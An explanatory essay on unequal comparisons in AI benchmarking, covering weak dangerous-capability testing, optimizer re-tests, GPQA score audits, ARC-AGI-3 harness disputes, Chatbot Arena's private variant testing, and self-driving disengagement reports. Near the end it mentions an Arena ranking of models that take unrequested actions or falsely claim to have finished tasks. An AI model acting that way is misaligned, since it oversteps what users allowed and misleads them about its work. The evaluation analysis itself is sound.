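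Stein-Perlman also thinks the companies test their models too weakly. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already obtained 0.51 with the older model. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but, he says, didn't explain why. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of this kind rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company allowed several attempts. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it said that one biology test could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. When it released Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on that test and didn't mention the earlier warning.

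Stein-Perlman admits he cherry-picked his examples of weak testing, so they can't show how common the problem is. One reader replied that the companies may be right to set a high bar, because the tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job and so overstate what a model could do in practice. This argument might justify the companies' conclusions, but readers could judge it only if the companies made it themselves and also applied it to impressive scores on ordinary benchmarks.

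OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability without the safeguards used in the public product. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous model. Because older flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI also built a version of the benchmark from flaws discovered in the preceding three months. A developer that wanted a reassuringly low score would have had little reason to remove the safeguards, though a high score can also help sell a model to security firms.

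## Repeating the comparison under equal conditions

A release table can't show how a rival would have scored if the testers had set it up as carefully as their own model. To find out, someone has to repeat the comparison. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for *optimizers*, the rules that adjust a model's parameters after each batch of training data.

### Eleven optimizers with equal tuning

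Most developers of large language models train them with an optimizer called AdamW. Inventors of newer optimizers often claim that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that AdamW had lost many of these comparisons because nobody had set it up properly.

The researchers therefore tuned AdamW and ten alternatives in the same way. An optimizer has several settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. They changed one setting at a time, kept the value that worked best, and repeated the process until no change improved the result. They did this for models of up to about 500 million parameters, then extrapolated the best settings to models of 1.2 billion. To compare speeds, they measured how much text each optimizer needed to reduce a model's prediction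 error to a given level.

No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best ones were about 1.3 times as fast on the smallest models and only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest. That last figure is based on the amount of text used rather than the time taken, and the best alternatives need extra calculation at every step. Good programming can keep this below 10%, but on the largest models it could still use up most of the gain.

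A single neglected setting, the learning rate, could explain many of the larger claims. At least seven papers had used a training recipe that OpenAI published with GPT-3 in 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a model of 100 million parameters twice as fast. A new optimizer that was only as good as AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast.

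Comparisons can be unequal without anyone intending it. Inventors try many settings for a new optimizer because they don't yet know what suits it. For AdamW, they can copy the settings from a respected paper, which saves money and looks like the neutral choice. Suppose two methods are identical, and each one's scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 3 across settings. The best of 20 tries averages about 75.6, so an inventor who tries 20 settings for one method and one for the other will typically find a false improvement of more than five points. The next inventor may copy the same weak baseline and beat it too, so several papers can seem to confirm one another.

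Wen and colleagues used the same search procedure to choose settings for every optimizer, but let the settings themselves differ. Lion, one of the alternatives to AdamW, works best when a setting called weight decay is about 0.6, while AdamW works best at about 0.1, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them.

Careful re-tests can still disagree. Wen and colleagues found that an optimizer called Muon beat one called Mars, while another team working at the same time found the opposite. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is how much text each team fed the model between adjustments. The other team used at most 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its most carefully tuned experiments, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Each amount suited the team's hardware. In Wen and colleagues' own experiments, two other optimizers overtook Muon when models trained on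 eight times as much text as a common rule of thumb recommends. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, lists about eight such differences between optimizer papers, including hardware, model size and tuning effort, and concludes that they make it hard to tell where a reported gain comes from.

### Do developers inflate their own scores?

Developers don't seem to exaggerate their own models' scores by much on GPQA Diamond, a well-known benchmark made up of 198 GPQA questions. Epoch AI, a research group, compared developers' published scores with its own results for eight models. The last column below shows how large the difference between the two scores would have had to be to count as statistically significant in Epoch AI's test.

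| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
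| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the differences was significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But its test could reliably detect only large exaggerations. Epoch AI's score for GPT-5 had a standard error of 2.2 points, so a difference had to exceed 4.3 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the usual 5% level. If OpenAI had inflated the score by exactly 4.3 points, the test would have missed it about half the time, because random error is as likely to raise Epoch AI's own result as to lower it. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting an exaggeration of about 6.2 points for GPT-5, or about 9 points for Claude Opus 4.1, whose score had a standard error of 3.2 points.

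Much smaller exaggerations could change a ranking. The published scores of Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are within 1.8 points of one another. OpenAI could have added two points to GPT-5's score, moved it from third place to first, and still passed.

Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's. The seven exclude Mistral's score, which came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. The average difference is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the errors are independent. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is also compatible with developers typically adding two or three points. Comparing the answers question by question would be a sharper test. Standard errors of this size largely reflect chance in which questions are on the test, and both sides used the same questions, so the comparison would remove most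 of that variation. Developers would have to publish their models' answers to make this possible.

The table is still good news for developers. Both sets of scores put the eight models in exactly the same order.

This doesn't contradict the optimizer study. Epoch AI checked the scores that developers gave their own models, while Wen and colleagues checked how well inventors had set up the method they hoped to beat. A developer can report its own score accurately and still win unfairly because its rival's score is too low. GPQA also needs very little software around the model, so there is less to set up badly than in a test of agents.

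### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts models into simple two-dimensional games without telling them the rules or the goal. Models score higher for solving levels in fewer actions, measured against human players. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8% in July 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's model reached 30.2% on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

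Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had lowered Sol's score. Sol writes private reasoning before it acts, but the harness deleted this reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the conversation once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two features it uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

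The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI's article doesn't mention Anthropic. OpenAI tested Sol on 25 public games, whereas Opus 5's score comes from a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish, so the two figures can't show which model is better. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, but in the official harness Sol scored higher on them (13.3%) than on the unpublished ones (7.8%), so it isn't clear which way to correct for the difference.

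The Decoder also reports a dispute about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an old programming interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it did, ARC Prize gave both models the same test but under unequal conditions.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's argument. He ruled out any harness built for the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clear to readers.

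### The scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a table showing Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used its own harness, but not that the other two had used ARC Prize's. The Next Web later admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison with Sol without mentioning the different harnesses. The mismatch put OpenAI's older model at a disadvantage as well as Anthropic's, and it made Astra's improvement look larger than it was.

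ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides data for a fairer comparison. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. The *Standard harness* is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The *Provider Adapter* uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
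|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra's best score beats Opus 5's by 32.5 points, compared with 69.7 in OpenAI's table. This comparison still favors Astra, because ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort. At high effort, Astra's lead is 24.6 points, although the two companies may not mean the same thing by "high". Astra was far ahead in every version of the comparison, but its lead in OpenAI's table was more than twice its largest lead in the Standard harness.

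Spending can also differ between systems. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000. An exception like this is fair only if rival systems can get it too.

OpenAI says on its launch page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". A company can apply that rule to every model, but it helps most when a model has many runs to choose from. If six effort levels were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.5 points too high on average. Astra's 99.9% is 1.6 points above the average of its six Provider Adapter scores.

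The same rule may explain a change OpenAI made before the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. That figure matches ARC Prize's maximum-effort result, and the published 99.9% matches ARC Prize's high-effort result.

Forlini also compared archived copies of the launch page and found that other scores had changed within hours. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83% the next day. Astra's hallucination rate dropped from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. Other changes made Astra look worse by comparison. OpenAI raised Fable 5.1's score on a medical benchmark by 1.5 points and Opus 5's by 1.9, and it raised Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%.

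The maths scores moved so much partly because the test is small. The published percentages fit a set of 41 problems, so Fable 5.1's fall of almost ten points is a difference of four problems. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each available model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised that scores had shifted so close to a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford pointed out that a company can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers, a practice known as "benchmaxxing".

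The archived pages fit either explanation. OpenAI made a handful of changes in both directions and reversed several of them, which is too little evidence to show that it was favouring its own model. Chen suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI eventually did so for the hacking test. It restored Sol's 5.5% and added a footnote explaining that Sol had run into a limit on the number of turns, and scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

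OpenAI handled harnesses more evenly elsewhere on the same page. To compare how often models misbehave when operating a computer, it ran its own models and Anthropic's in one generic harness, which it said was for fairness. It put the results with its own additional safeguards in a separate row. The same layout for ARC-AGI-3 would have put Astra's 62.7% next to Opus 5's 30.2%, with the 99.9% in a separate row.

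### The same harness or the best harness

Equal conditions can mean running both models in the same harness or running each in the harness that suits it best. The two setups can produce different winners.

In December 2023, Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, but the two models had been tested differently. Gemini had used a procedure that draws on 32 reasoned answers to each question, while GPT-4 had used a plain prompt with five examples. Google's technical report also compared the models under equal conditions. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with the plain prompt, and Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with Google's procedure. In February 2025, xAI's launch chart for Grok 3 scored its model on the most common of 64 answers to each question in a maths competition, but showed only single-answer scores for OpenAI's o3-mini.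 OpenAI's model scored higher when both gave a single answer.

ARC Prize originally insisted on one harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who write software for it. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its hand-made harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill behind the 97.1% evidently came from the people who built the harness. A shared harness also stops a company from winning just because it spent more on preparation.

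The argument for testing each model in its best harness is that a shared harness may fit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes that reasoning puts them in a situation they rarely face in ChatGPT. Using this harness for every model is like comparing the optimizers Lion and AdamW with the weight decay that suits AdamW. Customers also use the whole product, so they have little reason to care how a model performs without features that come with it.

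By the end of 2026, which company led on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness. The Standard scores below and the Provider Adapter scores for the OpenAI and Google models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. It is presumably also a Provider Adapter score, since it is far above the model's Standard score and the same list uses the Provider Adapter score for Gemini 4 Argon.

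| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness and loses by 2.3 with the Provider Adapter. The loss might be due to chance, because ARC Prize reports single runs and GPT-6 Astra's six Provider Adapter scores were spread over 3.2 points. Chance is less likely to explain why Fable 5.2 lost its lead, or why Gemini 4 Argon went from 31 points behind Fable 5.2 to almost level. The gains with the Provider Adapter also support OpenAI's complaint about Sol, and suggest that the Standard harness disadvantaged Google's model even more.

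Which column to use depends on the decision. A company should look at the Standard scores if it plans to put a model into its own simple software without the developer's features for managing memory, and at the Provider Adapter scores if it will use those features. An airline buying a complete booking agent from firm A or firm B should test each agent as sold. If it only wants a model to run inside its existing booking system, it should test both firms' models in that system.

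A "best harness" rule also has to specify who may build the harness and how much effort they may put in. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, introduces Schema, a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99% with Schema. Zeng and colleagues re-ran games with low scores, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result, which can only raise scores. Anyone can study the public games in advance, so Schema might also do worse on new ones.

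Better harnesses exist for Anthropic's models too. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built one that took Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. Anthropic could have made Opus 5 look like the stronger model by comparing that result with Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness. OpenAI would have objected, with good reason, that the two models were tested in different harnesses.

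## Leaderboards and the selection of what gets ranked

Companies could avoid some of these arguments about test conditions by letting the public compare answers without knowing whose model wrote them. Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, has offered such comparisons since May 2023. It began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its rankings soon influenced buyers, investors and the press. The vote is about as even-handed as a test can be, but developers have a say in which of their models appear in the public ranking.

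### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors can send as many further messages as they like before they pick the better answer, declare a tie or reject both. Arena picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Votes cast after seeing the names don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

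Arena then applies the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. It gives each model *i* a strength β and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each AI model's strength, choosing the values that make the observed votes most probable. It then converts them to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Leaving ties aside, a model with 1,300 points should beat one with 1,200 in 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 64% of votes. Counting wins alone would favor models matched against weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for opponents' strength and can compare two models that have never been matched against each other.

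The leading models are rated close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. That is a gap of 56 rating points, or about three points per place on average, so a small error in a model's rating can move it several places.

The formula is also an approximation. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

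The blind vote removes several kinds of unequal treatment. Voters can't favour a company whose name they can't see, so they pass the swap test automatically. Both models answer the same prompt, written by a member of the public, and neither developer grades the answers or copies an old score for its rival. Voters may still favour a style. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better. Blinding also doesn't affect decisions made before the vote. Developers decide which versions to enter, and Arena decides how often to show them and when to retire them.

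### Private tests, sampling and data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated those earlier decisions in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined several sources covering 243 models from 42 developers and about 2 million battles, Arena's name for its paired comparisons.

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. To find out who was doing this, researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. On the main leaderboard, 27 codenamed models identified themselves as Meta's, shortly before Meta launched Llama 4. They found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for questions about images. The researchers attributed ten private models to Google and seven to Amazon, but none to university labs.

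Models can be wrong about who made them, as GPT-4o was when it identified itself as Claude. One of the codenamed models gave Meta as its maker 73 times, but another did so only once. *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Cohere Labs, where several of the researchers worked, later corrected the figures for Google. Arena's published reply to the paper doesn't dispute the number for Meta.

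Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. Google and OpenAI each had a model that took part in 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. Developers with many models have more chances of an unusually high peak. With only about 150 battles collected a day, chance could add several percentage points to a peak, but not enough to explain the gap between 3.3% and 34%.

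More battles bring a developer more user prompts, which it can use to improve its models. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Those totals partly reflect how many models each group had, so the imbalance per model is smaller than they suggest. If the other 119 models were all proprietary, each received about 0.52% of the data on average, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for an open-source one.

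A developer's access to Arena data also depends on who hosts its model. A developer that serves its own model to Arena sees every prompt the model receives, while one whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model.

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers counted 205 that it had almost stopped showing. By their figures, this had happened to 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models. A difference of eight or nine percentage points among 243 models could be due to chance.

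Retiring a model can distort the ranking even if Arena retires all kinds of models at the same rate. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a retired model that was good at Russian would keep a score from a time when fewer prompts were in Russian. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. They withdrew one model halfway through, just as the mix of tasks changed, and the final order of the models changed as well. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirement distorted Arena's.

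The researchers also trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of prompts, compared with 42.7% for the copy trained with 30% Arena data and 49.9% for the copy trained with 70%. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were learning to do well on Arena rather than improving in general. But a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of how well a model answers ordinary people's questions, which is what Arena data would be expected to teach.

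### The best of 27 scores

Private testing would help a developer even if all of its variants were equally good. Their scores would still differ, because different people vote on different prompts, and the developer could release whichever variant scored highest.

If N scores are independent and each has probability F(*x*) of falling below *x*, all N fall below *x* with probability F(*x*)^N. For 27 variants, this equals one half when F(*x*) = 0.5^(1/27), or about 0.975. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the median top score is therefore 1.95 standard deviations above the true score. The mean top score is slightly higher, at 2.0 standard deviations, because chance occasionally produces a very high score.

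Converting this into points requires the standard error of a score, which is about 347/√n points after *n* votes against evenly matched opponents. That is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 points for 3,000.

| Equal variants tested | Top score above the truth, in standard errors | In points, 1,000 votes each | In points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
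| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

If adjacent places are three points apart, testing 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each and publishing only the best score would move a model up about seven places. Readers who knew about the tests could discount the score, as they could for a vendor that shows its best result out of five, but Arena's readers didn't know how many variants had been tested.

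Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. Those versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

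Their simulation is less convincing. They gave the variants an average true score of 1,200 and calculated how the best score grew with the number of variants. The researchers report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 in the main text. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, since more variants should produce a larger gain. The gain also depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had to assume.

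### Arena's reply

In a point-by-point reply, Arena objected that the researchers had based the 100-point figure on an arbitrary spread unrelated to real models. Arena estimated that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks to zero as new people vote. The calculation above gives 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible and 100 is far too high for luck alone. Near the top of the leaderboard, though, 11 points moves a model up three or four places.

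Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. With margins of about 21 points, two identical models would typically differ by 12 points, so a difference of 17 could easily be chance. But this doesn't answer the criticism, since a developer that keeps the higher of two scores benefits from chance differences. The two versions of the larger model also had overlapping margins, but their 38-point difference is more than twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one of them.

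Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer may test as many variants as it likes if there is capacity, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. It had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It also denied having an unstated policy, saying that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would explicitly state that developers may test multiple variants. Developers could evidently have known about private testing without knowing that they could enter 27 models at once.

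Two of the objections concern data. Arena said the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama, and that the true share was 40.9%. The paper now gives separate figures for open-weight and open-source models that add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains. Arena also objected that the 112% gain was measured on a fixed set of prompts and scored by a model, with no human votes. That is correct, so the result doesn't show that training on Arena data would double a model's win rate on Arena.

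Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users enjoy them more. Willison also quotes Arena's defence that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. He found this defence disappointing because the developer can look at all the private scores before deciding which model to release.

### Selecting for luck and selecting for taste

New votes reduce the effect of luck. If a variant's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 3,000 votes from new users will cut the error to about 5.5 points, even if Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation. If Arena discards the old votes, the error disappears on average. Hays and colleagues agree that developers gain nothing from noise in private tests if the public score uses only new data. Before the dispute, however, Arena counted votes from the beginning of testing and could publish a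 score after 2,000 votes. A model's first public score could therefore include the lucky votes that had led its developer to choose it, just when journalists were writing about the launch.

Voters also like some variants more than others, and new votes don't remove that advantage. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 8 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 10, since √(8² + 6²) = 10, and the winner is on average 20 points above the family's average. New votes would remove the 7.2 of those points that are luck and leave the 12.8 that reflect a real difference in what voters prefer.

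Arena sees nothing wrong with this, because "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." That is reasonable if customers get the variant that was ranked and Arena voters' preferences match what customers need. Rivals might still object that the developer had 27 attempts to please voters while they had one.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, the version it released to the public wasn't the one ranked on Arena's leaderboard. The ranked version, a variant of Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules. More votes for the customised model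 would only have made the score more precise for a model that people couldn't download.

### The swap test for Cohere and Arena

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or Cohere Labs, by Hemmadi's count, and Cohere's newest model was then 19th on the leaderboard. A company in that position benefits if people trust the ranking less. Singh and colleagues disclosed that some of them had submitted models and that they began the study because Arena seemed to be showing one of those models too rarely.

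If Cohere had tested 27 variants and Meta's researchers had exposed it, the count would be just as informative and the best-of-27 calculation would be the same. Some of the other evidence is less convincing when the roles are reversed, because Cohere would probably have complained if Meta's researchers had judged it by its busiest day or had produced a 100-point advantage from a spread they chose.

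Arena's reply has similar weaknesses. It compared Cohere's nine private tests with the smaller numbers from xAI and OpenAI, but not with the 43 the researchers attributed to Meta. If Meta had complained about Cohere, Arena would hardly have left out Meta's own tests. And if a 17-point gap between two copies of a Cohere model is not meaningful, neither is the same gap between a Google model and an OpenAI model with equally wide margins of error. Arena has since moved towards applying that standard to everyone by reporting a *rank spread* beside each model's rank, which shows the best and worst places consistent with the margins of error.

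Arena's rule on private testing passes the swap test because it lets every developer submit many variants. The rule still helps developers that can afford to build many.

Hays and colleagues at MIT later confirmed part of the criticism. They studied developers that publicly list several copies of a model, which is slightly different from testing them in private. They proved that under Arena's method, given enough models and votes, a developer with a realistic chance of coming first gains by entering another copy. In simulations based on the leaderboard of 1 January 2026, one extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. The simulations assumed that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, an assumption that favours Arena.

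They also proposed a remedy, in which each developer ranks its own models and no model may keep a higher score than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose Cohere had ranked the copy that scored 1,052 above the one that scored 1,069. The lower-ranked copy's score would then drop to 1,052. If the higher-ranked copy had scored 1,069, it would have kept that score. Either way, Cohere's best result would be the score of the copy it chose in advance, so submitting a second copy would give it no extra chance of a high score. The remedy works less well if developers don't know which of their models is better, or have a reason to misreport it.

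### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score, limit the number of private variants, retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, choose which models to show based on how uncertain their scores are, and list the models it removes. Arena adopted the last of these. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from June 2025, and all the votes behind the leaderboard from July. The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the list but promises to release only portions of Arena's data.

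Arena also changed how it handles models that developers have tested in private. It first planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every model tested anonymously before release, but requires only "enough" new votes. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested version and the public version are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ, a rule that would have applied to Maverick.

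Developers can still test several variants and withdraw them, and they receive the results privately. But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test and Arena publishes the score. Arena says it weights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores. The weighting deals with the ranking but not with access to data, because Arena still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models. Only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so the rest can include an unreleased one.

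An earlier version of the policy, dated 30 April 2026, also let developers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The current version does not mention this option.

Arena has become a large business. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported another $200 million in October at $3.1 billion. The site is free for visitors, and Arena earns its money by selling evaluations based on their feedback. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put its annualised revenue at $100 million in June.

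When Arena announced the October funding, it said that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI (IT之家, 2026). It also introduced a ranking of how often models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's models did well on the preliminary version, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth.

Arena is a third-party evaluator in that it doesn't sell a competing model, but its customers include the labs it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. This doesn't show that paying customers get better scores, and blind voting would make it hard to raise their scores directly. Arena could more easily favour them by testing more of their variants or showing their models more often. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, because Arena's policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tested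 before choosing one.

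## Self-driving cars compared by disengagements and by crashes

California and the US government require self-driving car companies to report certain failures, so these companies can withhold less than developers on Arena can. People have used the reports to rank the companies, but most of these rankings are unjustified.

### What California counted

A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to manual driving because the technology failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements once a year. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a company had to explain the cause of each disengagement in plain language, give the type of road, say who had switched the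 system off, and list each car's monthly mileage. Anyone could therefore divide disengagements by mileage and rank the companies.

Disengagement counts are hard to compare because each company decided when its drivers should take over. Suppose a cautious firm and a bold firm each test their cars for 100,000 miles. The cautious firm tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and the bold firm tells them to wait until a crash seems imminent.

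| | Cautious firm | Bold firm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the software | 10 | 20 |
| Errors the driver catches in time | 10 | 16 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 90 | 0 |
| Disengagements | 100 | 16 |
| Crashes | 0 | 4 |

The cautious firm has better software and no crashes, but it has a disengagement every 1,000 miles, compared with every 6,250 miles for the bold firm. Ranked by disengagements, it would look six times worse. The wording of the rule also allowed it to review the 90 unnecessary takeovers, decide that safe operation hadn't required them, and report only the other 10. It would then have a better rate than the bold firm without changing its cars.

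Routes could distort the figures just as badly. Suppose every company's cars need a takeover once per 1,000 miles downtown and once per 10,000 miles in the suburbs. A company that did 90% of its testing downtown would report 91 disengagements in 100,000 miles, and one that did 90% in the suburbs would report 19. Outsiders couldn't correct for this, because companies had to report the type of road for each disengagement but not the miles driven on each type.

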